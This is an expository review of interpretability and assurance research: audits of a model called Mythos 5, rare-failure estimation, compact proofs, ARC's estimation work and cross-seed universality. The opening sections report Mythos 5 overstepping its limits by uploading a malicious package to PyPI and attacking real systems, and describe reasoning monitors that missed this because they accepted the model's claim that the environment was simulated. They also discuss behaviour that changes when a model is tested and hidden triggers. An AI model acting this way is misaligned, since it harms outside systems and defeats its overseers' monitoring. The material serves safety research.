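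The earlier judgement did come into question. Fable 5 shared a system card with a sister model, Mythos 5, which was involved in the most serious of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed six days later. In that card, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as better aligned than most earlier Claude models', but noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The audit had therefore found the right kind of problem, but Anthropic says it gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and Opus 5 about 30 percent. This is consistent with Opus 5 having no new problem, though 30 percent is still worrying.

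Internal evidence can also help check whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked inside Mythos Preview for signs of this recognition that the model did not put into words, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed. If the model behaves worse after this, the original results made it look better behaved than it is; unchanged behaviour reduces that concern, provided the intervention really removed the recognition. In similar work on Claude Sonnet, simple steering did better than more complex methods, as Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

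The Mythos 5 incident shows what internal evidence can add after something has gone wrong. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings simulated. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have relied on the models' statements about their beliefs.

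Behavioural experiments were the main reason for the change. Anthropic showed the outputs of the model's tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. In the incident itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in near 45 percent, as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the upload by the original route.

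Anthropic then used two tools to look for unspoken doubts in the activations. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in matched sentences. The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a paragraph of plain text. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, these paragraphs indicated that the environment was real.

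Anthropic says these results only "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented. The autoencoder's text can contain fabrications. When it describes the model as "building a justification for continuing", it may just be summarising the argument the model is openly writing. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than the internal readings, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting what the model writes.

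A second model, an unreleased research model, had also attacked real systems. The internal tools found no sign of unstated doubts in its reasoning, except in one passage where it seemed to rationalise carrying on. How reassuring this is depends on how often the tools would detect such doubts if they existed. Researchers could estimate this with a positive control, by training a model to hold a doubt that it never writes down and counting how often the tools report it. Anthropic concluded overall that it "found no evidence" of goals beyond the assigned task, but this does not establish how thorough the search could be.

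Developers can also ask narrower questions about how a flaw could cause harm, instead of asking whether any flaw exists. In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic judged its general reassurances insufficient and examined each of the most likely routes to sabotage separately. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the report's assessment of the risk level but questioned some of the evidence.

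### Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become something like an MRI scan for AI that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

Nanda had once shared the hope behind this but no longer expected any current line of research to make superintelligent systems highly reliable, and suggested a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard. Nanda complained that people rightly distrust what a deceptive model says but overlook equally deep problems with methods that examine its internals. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda added that no other method could guarantee the absence of deception either.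 Nanda recommended using several imperfect defences, and made an exception for breakthroughs by future AI researchers, whose effects are hard to predict.

The two positions are compatible, because detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is a much lower standard than near-certainty about a superintelligence. As of December 2026, published results fall well short of even the lower standard. In *AuditBench*, the internal tools averaged less than 50 percent on the group of models where they helped, and that figure includes what the agent learned by chatting. Anthropic found the Mythos 5 incident by searching transcripts, and its internal analysis afterwards was inconclusive. Developers still have some time and may have better unpublished tools, but there is little sign that they will meet the goal.

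Nanda's forecast about superintelligence remains untested, since weak tools today don't prove that strong ones are impossible. The advice to combine methods has held up better, partly because behavioural methods have failed too. Nanda thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning was probably a more promising safeguard than interpretability. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

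## Proofs and numerical estimates about a network's behaviour

Some research gives a proven limit, or at least a calculated estimate, for how often a network fails on a specified set of inputs. Unlike an audit that finds no hidden goals, such a result does not depend for its value on how many real flaws auditors would catch, which nobody knows. It is a much stronger claim than any list of findings about components, and researchers have so far produced such results only for small networks or narrow sets of inputs.

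### What a run of clean tests shows

The cheapest bound comes from testing. Suppose a model fails on an unknown share $r$ of inputs, and a tester draws $n$ of them independently and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-r)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

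Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the failure rate. A service that answers a billion requests a day with a failure rate just below that would fail almost 300,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when the true rate is far below $1/n$, $n$ tests almost always produce zero failures, so the count can't be used to distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

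The bound also holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so billions of tests with today's date would find no failures. The source matters even without a hidden trigger. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 language models consume extreme amounts of resources, and the estimates vary substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the source of the prompts is stated.

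Testers can do better than plain sampling if they look where failures are common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of a case $x$ and $Q(x)$ its probability under the tester's own choice, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a failure}]\right].$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the answers a model might give to one query. The method steers the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to reflect how likely the original model is to give them. With 500 samples, it can estimate the probability of a harmful answer when that probability is around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain 0.05 harmful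 answers on average. The method relies on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original, because the estimate will usually miss any kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces.

### A proof about picking the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs instead of sampling to establish how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, few enough for a computer to run every one. This brute-force check is a valid proof and gives each transformer's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent. But each extra input number multiplies the work by more than 64, and with ten numbers there would be about $10^{18}$ inputs.

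Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs, measuring length by the arithmetic needed to check them. They first worked out how the networks do the task. Each network has one attention head and no MLP block, which leaves three parts to examine. The first sets how much attention the last position pays to each number. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 when a number increases by 1, so the largest number usually gets most of it. The second copies whatever the head attends to into the output. The third, a direct path around the head, contributes almost nothing.

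This understanding shortens the proof. The head's output is a weighted average of the four numbers' contributions, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network closer to a wrong answer than copies of the worst one would. If the network is right on the simple lists that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on the mixed lists built from them. There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations of three numbers. For each, the checker tries every possible number of copies and assumes the least favourable order.

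The researchers shortened the proof further by bounding the parts separately, using pairs instead of triples. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Its last column counts the values still needed to describe a network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about the network's structure.

| Proof | Operations | Proven minimum accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9 percent | 1 billion |
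| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3 percent | 16,000 |
| Check pairs, with an averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2 percent | 8,000 |
| Check pairs, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9 percent | 8,000 |
| Check pairs, with a simplified direct path and a crude bound on the rest | 2 million | 0.0003 percent | 8,000 |

Checking triples takes about 4 million times less computation than brute force, and it lowers the accuracy that researchers can prove by less than 5 percentage points. Reducing the computation further lowers the provable accuracy much more steeply. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in every row.

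The averaging trick shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the network's margin for the right answer is $u(a,b) + v(b,c)$, and the checker can afford to look at only two variables at a time. The cheap bound adds the smallest value of each term, which can never exceed the true minimum:

$$\min_{a,b} u(a,b) + \min_{b,c} v(b,c) \;\le\; \min_{a,b,c}\,[u(a,b) + v(b,c)].$$

The two minima on the left may occur at different values of $b$, but a real input has only one value of $b$. If $v$ depends mostly on $b$ and hardly on $c$, the checker can move the average of $v$ over $c$ into the first term and bound only the small remainder separately. The study of the network showed which parts barely vary, and using this doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

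### Why small unexplained errors ruin a proof

Ablation and causal scrubbing replace the values of the parts that an explanation leaves out with neutral or typical ones. A proof has to assume the worst values those parts could take, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. When they set one minor component to zero, average accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent, which would be good enough for most ablation studies. A proof must still show how much damage that component could do on the inputs where it matters most.

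Adding these worst cases together can greatly overstate the total error. A hundred errors of size 0.01 typically sum to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 1 if they all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the table of attention scores, which is the product of four matrices. A single pattern, "attend to larger numbers", accounts for nearly all of the table and is about 620 times stronger than the next. Keeping only that pattern in the finished product leaves a small error. When they instead simplified the matrices one by one and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound became worthless. They found no shorter way to show that the errors don't all reinforce each other than to multiply out the matrices.

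That happened within one layer, and a large language model has dozens. The explanations available for such a model also leave far more unexplained, such as the error terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs. Assuming the worst case for those terms would very probably leave no useful bound.

Compact proofs may be more useful for grading explanations than for certifying models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for grading because they favour accuracy and simplicity together, whichever method produced the explanation. The results on the small transformers fit this, since among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was actually close to a single pattern.

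### Estimates that treat the residue as random

Gross and colleagues suggest studying what a network typically does instead of its worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has built its research around this idea. Its researchers use a network's weights to estimate how often it will do something, treating whatever they can't explain as random until they find a reason not to. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be right, but errors that would add up in a proof can cancel.

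ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that the word has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even for a single neuron. A low average loss on 100 random inputs therefore does not count as evidence that the loss is low in general. ARC's *Competing with sampling* adds that the explanation behind an estimate is for an algorithm to use, so people need not understand it.

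The hope is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never appeared in a test. Wu and Hilton set up a small version of this problem with transformers of one, two and four layers. They chose eight kinds of random text and looked for tokens that the model would output with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To learn the true values they ran about 4.3 billion inputs, and they then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. (An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in the reference run, so the truth is itself a little uncertain at that end.)

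Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. The other two extrapolate from activations. The better of these two methods splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. This is valid only if the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts are often still dependent.

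Both approaches beat plain sampling, and searching for inputs generally beat extrapolation. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because a search has to find an input that causes the failure. If that is too hard, the search will probably give an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this does happen with the rarest tokens, while the older $n^2$ method tends to overestimate. They propose breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For instance, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million can be reached in eight steps of 1 in 10. At each step, their algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold for the next step. When over- and underestimates count about equally, this performs better than the $n^2$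 method on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost the same on the two-layer one. When underestimates count much more, the $n^2$ method can perform better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better error when the event is a catastrophe, though an estimate that is always too high would eventually stop being informative.

### From ten weights to 432

A method for real systems has to work on trained networks, and even tiny ones are hard to analyse. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The models in the family ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

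The smallest member of this family discussed there has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. Its decision depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in different regions of the plane. In most regions their relative size guarantees the right answer. In the two that matter they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the model errs only when the inputs are almost equal. The size of this thin wedge gives an error rate of about

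$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

ARC also has a test for whether an explanation is complete, which it calls surprise accounting. Each yes-or-no fact researchers had to check in the weights adds one bit, and a match to 1 part in 2,048 adds 11. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no greater than the bits of selection that training put into the model. The explanation of the ten-weight model totals about 40 bits and plausibly passes. For a deeper network, a list of everything the model does would fail, because it would take far more bits than the weights contain.

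ARC believes that it more or less understands a 32-weight model that is right 98.5 percent of the time. It does not understand the 432-weight version, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last. They used the idea to build a larger model by hand that reaches 99 percent. But most of the other neurons have dense connections, and the approximations left errors unaccounted for, so the work did not produce a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy. ARC posed finding such an estimate as an open challenge and said that matching plain sampling on most of the larger models, including this one, would be a major breakthrough.

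This comparison is a reason for caution about claims that cover most of a network's neurons, because a readable description of a neuron can be correct and still be no help in calculating how often the network is right.

### Random networks and the 2026 contest

ARC has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are random. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* how to estimate such a network's average output without running it. They describe the distribution of the inputs by its averages and covariances, plus higher-order terms, called cumulants, that measure departures from a bell curve. They then calculate how each layer changes these quantities, and the average after the final layer is the estimate.

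For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight layers, adding more terms eventually made the estimates worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. Given the same amount of computation as 5,695 samples, the estimates for four-layer networks had a relative error below 30 percent at probabilities 100 times too small for those samples to detect.

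The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares estimation for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after each training step, as the weights acquire structure. The researchers expect this to be much harder and have not done it.

Depth is the other obstacle. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the methods break down as networks get deeper and invites the public to improve them. The first scored phase used random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and well-designed sampling did best among the methods that entrants published. jamesrahenry, who finished in the middle of the field, reports that one team replaced every approximation in the standard formulas with the exact value, and that even this version would have placed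 only about fifth. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that most of the work on its entry went into formulas, and concludes that this "was the wrong branch".

These results are consistent with the May paper, since the advantage of formulas over sampling depends on a network's width and depth. In jamesrahenry's measurements, sampling overtook formulas at about 24 layers when networks were 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers when they were 1,024 wide. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* set the next networks at 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with entries due by 17 October 2026. Those dimensions should favour formulas, though success would still be a result about random networks.

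In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the programme about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The director thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation takes not much more work than training the network did.

### Formal claims over bounded domains

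Some researchers want interpretability to aim for proofs that cover every input in a precisely defined set. They would locate the mechanism behind a failure, change it, and then use formal methods to prove that, for every input in that set, the failure is gone and nothing else has changed. They think no foreseeable technique could prove that a leading language model will never produce harmful output.

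The choice of domain matters a great deal in formal verification. Gross and colleagues note that most of this work so far proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one given input don't change the network's answer.

| Network | Size | What verification covers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | About 138 million weights | Small changes to one given photograph |
| Advisory networks for avoiding aircraft collisions | 300 neurons each | A rule about the output, over a whole range of sensor readings |
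| The largest-of-four transformers | About 8,300 weights | Minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |

VGG-16 is among the largest networks that verification tools have handled, and a guarantee about one photograph does not extend to any other. The aircraft networks, which researchers verified in 2017 using Reluplex, have only five inputs. One rule they checked was that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Language models are harder to verify because they are larger and because attention multiplies activations by one another, which verification tools handle poorly.

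Under this proposal, a failed proof attempt can produce a specific input for which the claim is false, which is more useful than a low score. Rival explanations are also much less of a concern, because any explanation that passes is correct on the whole domain, whether or not others would pass too.

It is hard to choose a domain that is small enough to check and large enough to matter. "All prompts that fill this template with two names from this list" is easy to define, but "all requests for help with a crime" is not. A proof about one component may also miss another that does the same job, like the six interchangeable "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Combining proofs about many components brings back the problem of accumulating errors. Bounded proofs therefore seem a good goal for small controllers, filters and edits with an exact specification. If they were the goal for all of interpretability,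 they would exclude most of the questions people ask about language models, including whether a model has a hidden goal.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a network concerns a mathematical function with specified weights, arithmetic and inputs. Any claim beyond that rests on assumptions about the world. Computers round numbers, for instance, so Gross and colleagues had to deal separately with the difference between real numbers and the rounded ones a computer uses.

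The accuracy bounds for the small transformers rest on a more serious assumption, that all lists of four numbers are equally likely. The networks reliably copy only numbers from about 7 upwards, but lists made up entirely of smaller numbers are 1 in 7,000 of the total, so they hardly affect a bound on average accuracy. A proven accuracy of 95 percent would therefore give no assurance to a user who only enters numbers from 0 to 6. The problems that Winer says ARC still has to solve include handling real-world distributions of inputs and mathematically defining the behaviour that people want.

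A proof about an aircraft network assumes that the sensor readings are correct. Proofs about a network's function also do not cover the consequences of its outputs. Suppose someone had proved, before the Mythos 5 incident, that every command the model could issue was harmless inside a sealed network. The proof would have remained valid after the configuration error, even though the same commands would have reached real computers.

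## Claims that carry over from one network to another

A proof about a network no longer applies once a developer changes the weights. Most interpretability findings are less exact than proofs, and researchers often present them as facts about language models in general after studying one network. Whether a finding applies to a second network depends on how the two networks differ and on which part of the finding is meant to carry over.

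A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Two training runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights, but often with nearly the same accuracy. Some of the difference is only in the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so neuron 412 in one run has no special relation to neuron 412 in another. Other differences may affect the computation itself, because many tasks have several solutions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, treat a new seed as the smallest possible change. The similarity between networks trained from different seeds then gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after a change of size, architecture or training data.

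### Five ways in which two mechanisms can match

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five meanings of the claim that two networks have "the same circuit."

| Axis of correspondence | What the networks share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Both have heads that continue repeated patterns |
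| Positional | Where the parts are | These heads sit about halfway through both networks |
| Developmental | When the parts form in training | They appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How the parts connect to others | They read from a head that looks at the previous token |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | Their weights occupy the same region |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum, with the other axes adding detail and confidence. None of the five axes guarantees that the networks compute the function by the same steps. For example, two networks can both sort a list correctly but use different sorting methods. Gurnee and colleagues call sameness of steps algorithmic.

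To try out the scheme, Trott studied "1-back" attention heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The study covered nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Trott fed each network sentences from English stories at 16 points in training and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token.

The heads emerged at about the same time in every network, around step 1,000 of 143,000. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's score. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two different sizes. Larger networks developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location varied more than their timing. In the smallest Pythia, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds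 and layer 4 in others, and their location varied even more between sizes.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. The study also has too few measurements after step 1,000 to time the rise precisely. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and it is still unknown whether they affect the networks' predictions in the same way. Attending to the previous token is about the simplest useful thing a head can do, which makes this an easy case for generalisation.

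### The universality hypothesis and the neurons of GPT-2

The idea that different networks learn similar features is older than language-model interpretability. *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper on circuits in image classifiers, proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models. Its evidence included detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, which recurred in the early layers of many image models. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and use it to look up the features of each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and, in the paper's words, "hope they stop changing every year".

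In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that the same principles govern all these models, but each model implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

Gurnee and colleagues tested something close to the strong form. They ran five versions of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most. Picking the best of nearly 100,000 candidates will produce a decent correlation by luck, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer and subtracted the correlation they found that way. They called a neuron universal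 if the remaining correlation exceeded 0.5 on average.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. The share was similar in Pythia-160m but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16 percent. Most universal neurons had clear interpretations, such as responding to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. The researchers say there is no principled threshold, and the share that passes depends heavily on the one chosen. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), found that three quarters of the way through training, 5.7 percent of neurons in GPT-2 small passed at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.3 percent at 0.4 and 2.4 percent at 0.6.

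Nandan and colleagues also report that deleting the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while deleting the non-universal ones changed them very little. This suggests that universal neurons matter out of proportion to their number. But deletions in the first layer did far more damage than deletions elsewhere, and Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights. Comparing universal neurons with others of similar weight in the same layer would show whether universality itself contributes to their importance.

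These percentages don't mean that 95 or 99 percent of each seed's features are unique to it. Two networks might represent the same property along different directions, and then no single neuron in one would match a single neuron in the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that this is normal, and that features match across seeds once one network's activation space is rotated to line up with the other's. Its evidence comes from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m. It predicts that probes, steering directions and sparse autoencoders should transfer between seeds after this rotation, and that methods tied to individual weights should transfer less well.

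A fitted rotation is far more restricted than the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues used, but in 512 dimensions, the width of Pythia-70m's residual stream, it still has $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$ adjustable angles. The match therefore counts as evidence only if it also holds on text that was not used in the fitting.

### Which attention heads survive retraining

Circuits such as the one for indirect objects in GPT-2 consist largely of attention heads, and their names ("layer 9, head 6") refer to one training run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether a retrained network contains similar heads at all. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, 50 times each for models of two to eight layers and five times each for the 12-layer models. For head $h$ in run $m$, they looked in the same layer of every other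 run for the head with the most similar pattern of attention, and averaged the results:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\,\max_{j}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(A_h^{m},\, A_j^{n}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $A$ is a head's table of attention from each token to each earlier one, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such tables, averaged over 100 prompts.

In an eight-layer model, the average stability of heads was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability dipped in the middle layers across configurations, and the dip was larger in models with more layers and with longer prompts. In later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, though these correlations were small and noisy. Training with AdamW, a standard method that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models without making those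 models worse at predicting text.

Attention is never negative, so even two unrelated heads have some similarity, and taking the best match raises the score further. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of the heads recur. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within the early layers resemble one another, so any of them is easy to match, whereas heads in the middle layers are more distinct. This may explain part of the dip. The ranking of the layers by score is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

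The residual stream was more stable across retraining than the heads that write to it, which fits the idea that retrained networks compute similar information using different heads. A finding about what a model represents at a given depth may therefore hold after retraining even when a list of the responsible heads does not. However, Bali and colleagues used different scores for the heads and the residual stream, and the residual stream score is unaffected by rotations.

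### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can try to work out the entire algorithm. The standard task is modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 10 plus 3 makes 1. The experiments usually replace 12 with a prime number, such as 59 or 113.

In an early analysis, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, and adds the two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the Clock algorithm and found another, which they named Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, at

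$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

and the network reads the answer from the slice in which this point falls. The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is a weakness that researchers can look for. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. A single Pizza circle therefore cannot distinguish the two sums, and networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

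In a transformer whose attention was fixed to be uniform, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in scores for each circle, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. All the networks in the comparison answered new sums perfectly, so no one could have told them apart by test accuracy. The two algorithms also don't account for every network, since only about 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles at all.

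For two years this was a leading counterexample to universality. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, then argued that both kinds of network share a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which guarantees, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are neighbours on one ordering of the circle, and only the right answer is in all the sets. They derived that the number of orderings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and the trained networks fitted this prediction closely.

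In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to a group's neurons formed nearly the same flat disc, with two dimensions holding more than 99 percent of the variation. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first, instead formed a torus (the surface of a ring), of which the disc is a flattened version.

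The new analysis weakens the counterexample but doesn't settle what "the same algorithm" means. The output patterns that Zhong and colleagues measured still differ between the two networks, and McCracken and colleagues say that very different circuits can carry out the same abstract plan. Researchers can now give a single answer to how such networks solve the task in general, but they still have to examine a particular damaged network to predict which sums it will get wrong.

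### The same networks, two explanations

Chughtai and colleagues studied a wider family of tasks, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. One example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the network must say which single rearrangement has the same effect as doing one and then another. They proposed that networks turn each element $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiply the matrices, and score each candidate $c$ by

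$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(a\,b\,c^{-1}),$$

the sum of the diagonal entries, which is greatest when $c$ is the right answer. A group has several suitable sets of matrices, and a network can use any selection of them.

Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups with two architectures and four seeds each, and reported that every network used this algorithm. On the rearrangement task, networks trained from 50 different seeds varied in which sets of matrices they used and how many. The researchers took these results as good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

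Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different explanation. Almost every neuron they examined took only a few distinct values, which sorted the rearrangements into classes. Some neurons tracked whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Others helped determine whether a particular object ends up in a particular place, and together such facts identify the answer. Stander and colleagues supported this account with causal experiments. The earlier team had also used ablations, and replacing one network's outputs with those their formula predicted had even reduced the error.

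One team reported a universal algorithm in all its networks, but another team concluded that the networks don't use that algorithm. Fitting one explanation to networks trained from many random seeds shows that it applies generally, but if several explanations fit each network, as in the tiny XOR networks, the repetition doesn't help to choose between them.

### Comparing larger models

Few developers release versions of a large model trained from different random seeds, so comparisons at that scale usually involve models that differ in many ways at once. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that networks develop similar representations even when they learn from different datasets, with different objectives, or from images instead of text. One explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that models converge as they grow because they all model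 the same world. But the review also cites a 2026 result that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity.

A single score can hide what two models have in common. Sparse autoencoders don't solve this by themselves, because entry 5,000 in one model's dictionary doesn't correspond to entry 5,000 in another's. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, therefore compares inventories of concepts, which separates whether two models have a concept from which layer holds it. The study also measured how much each model shares between languages. The ranking of the languages was the same across models, but the amount of sharing differed.

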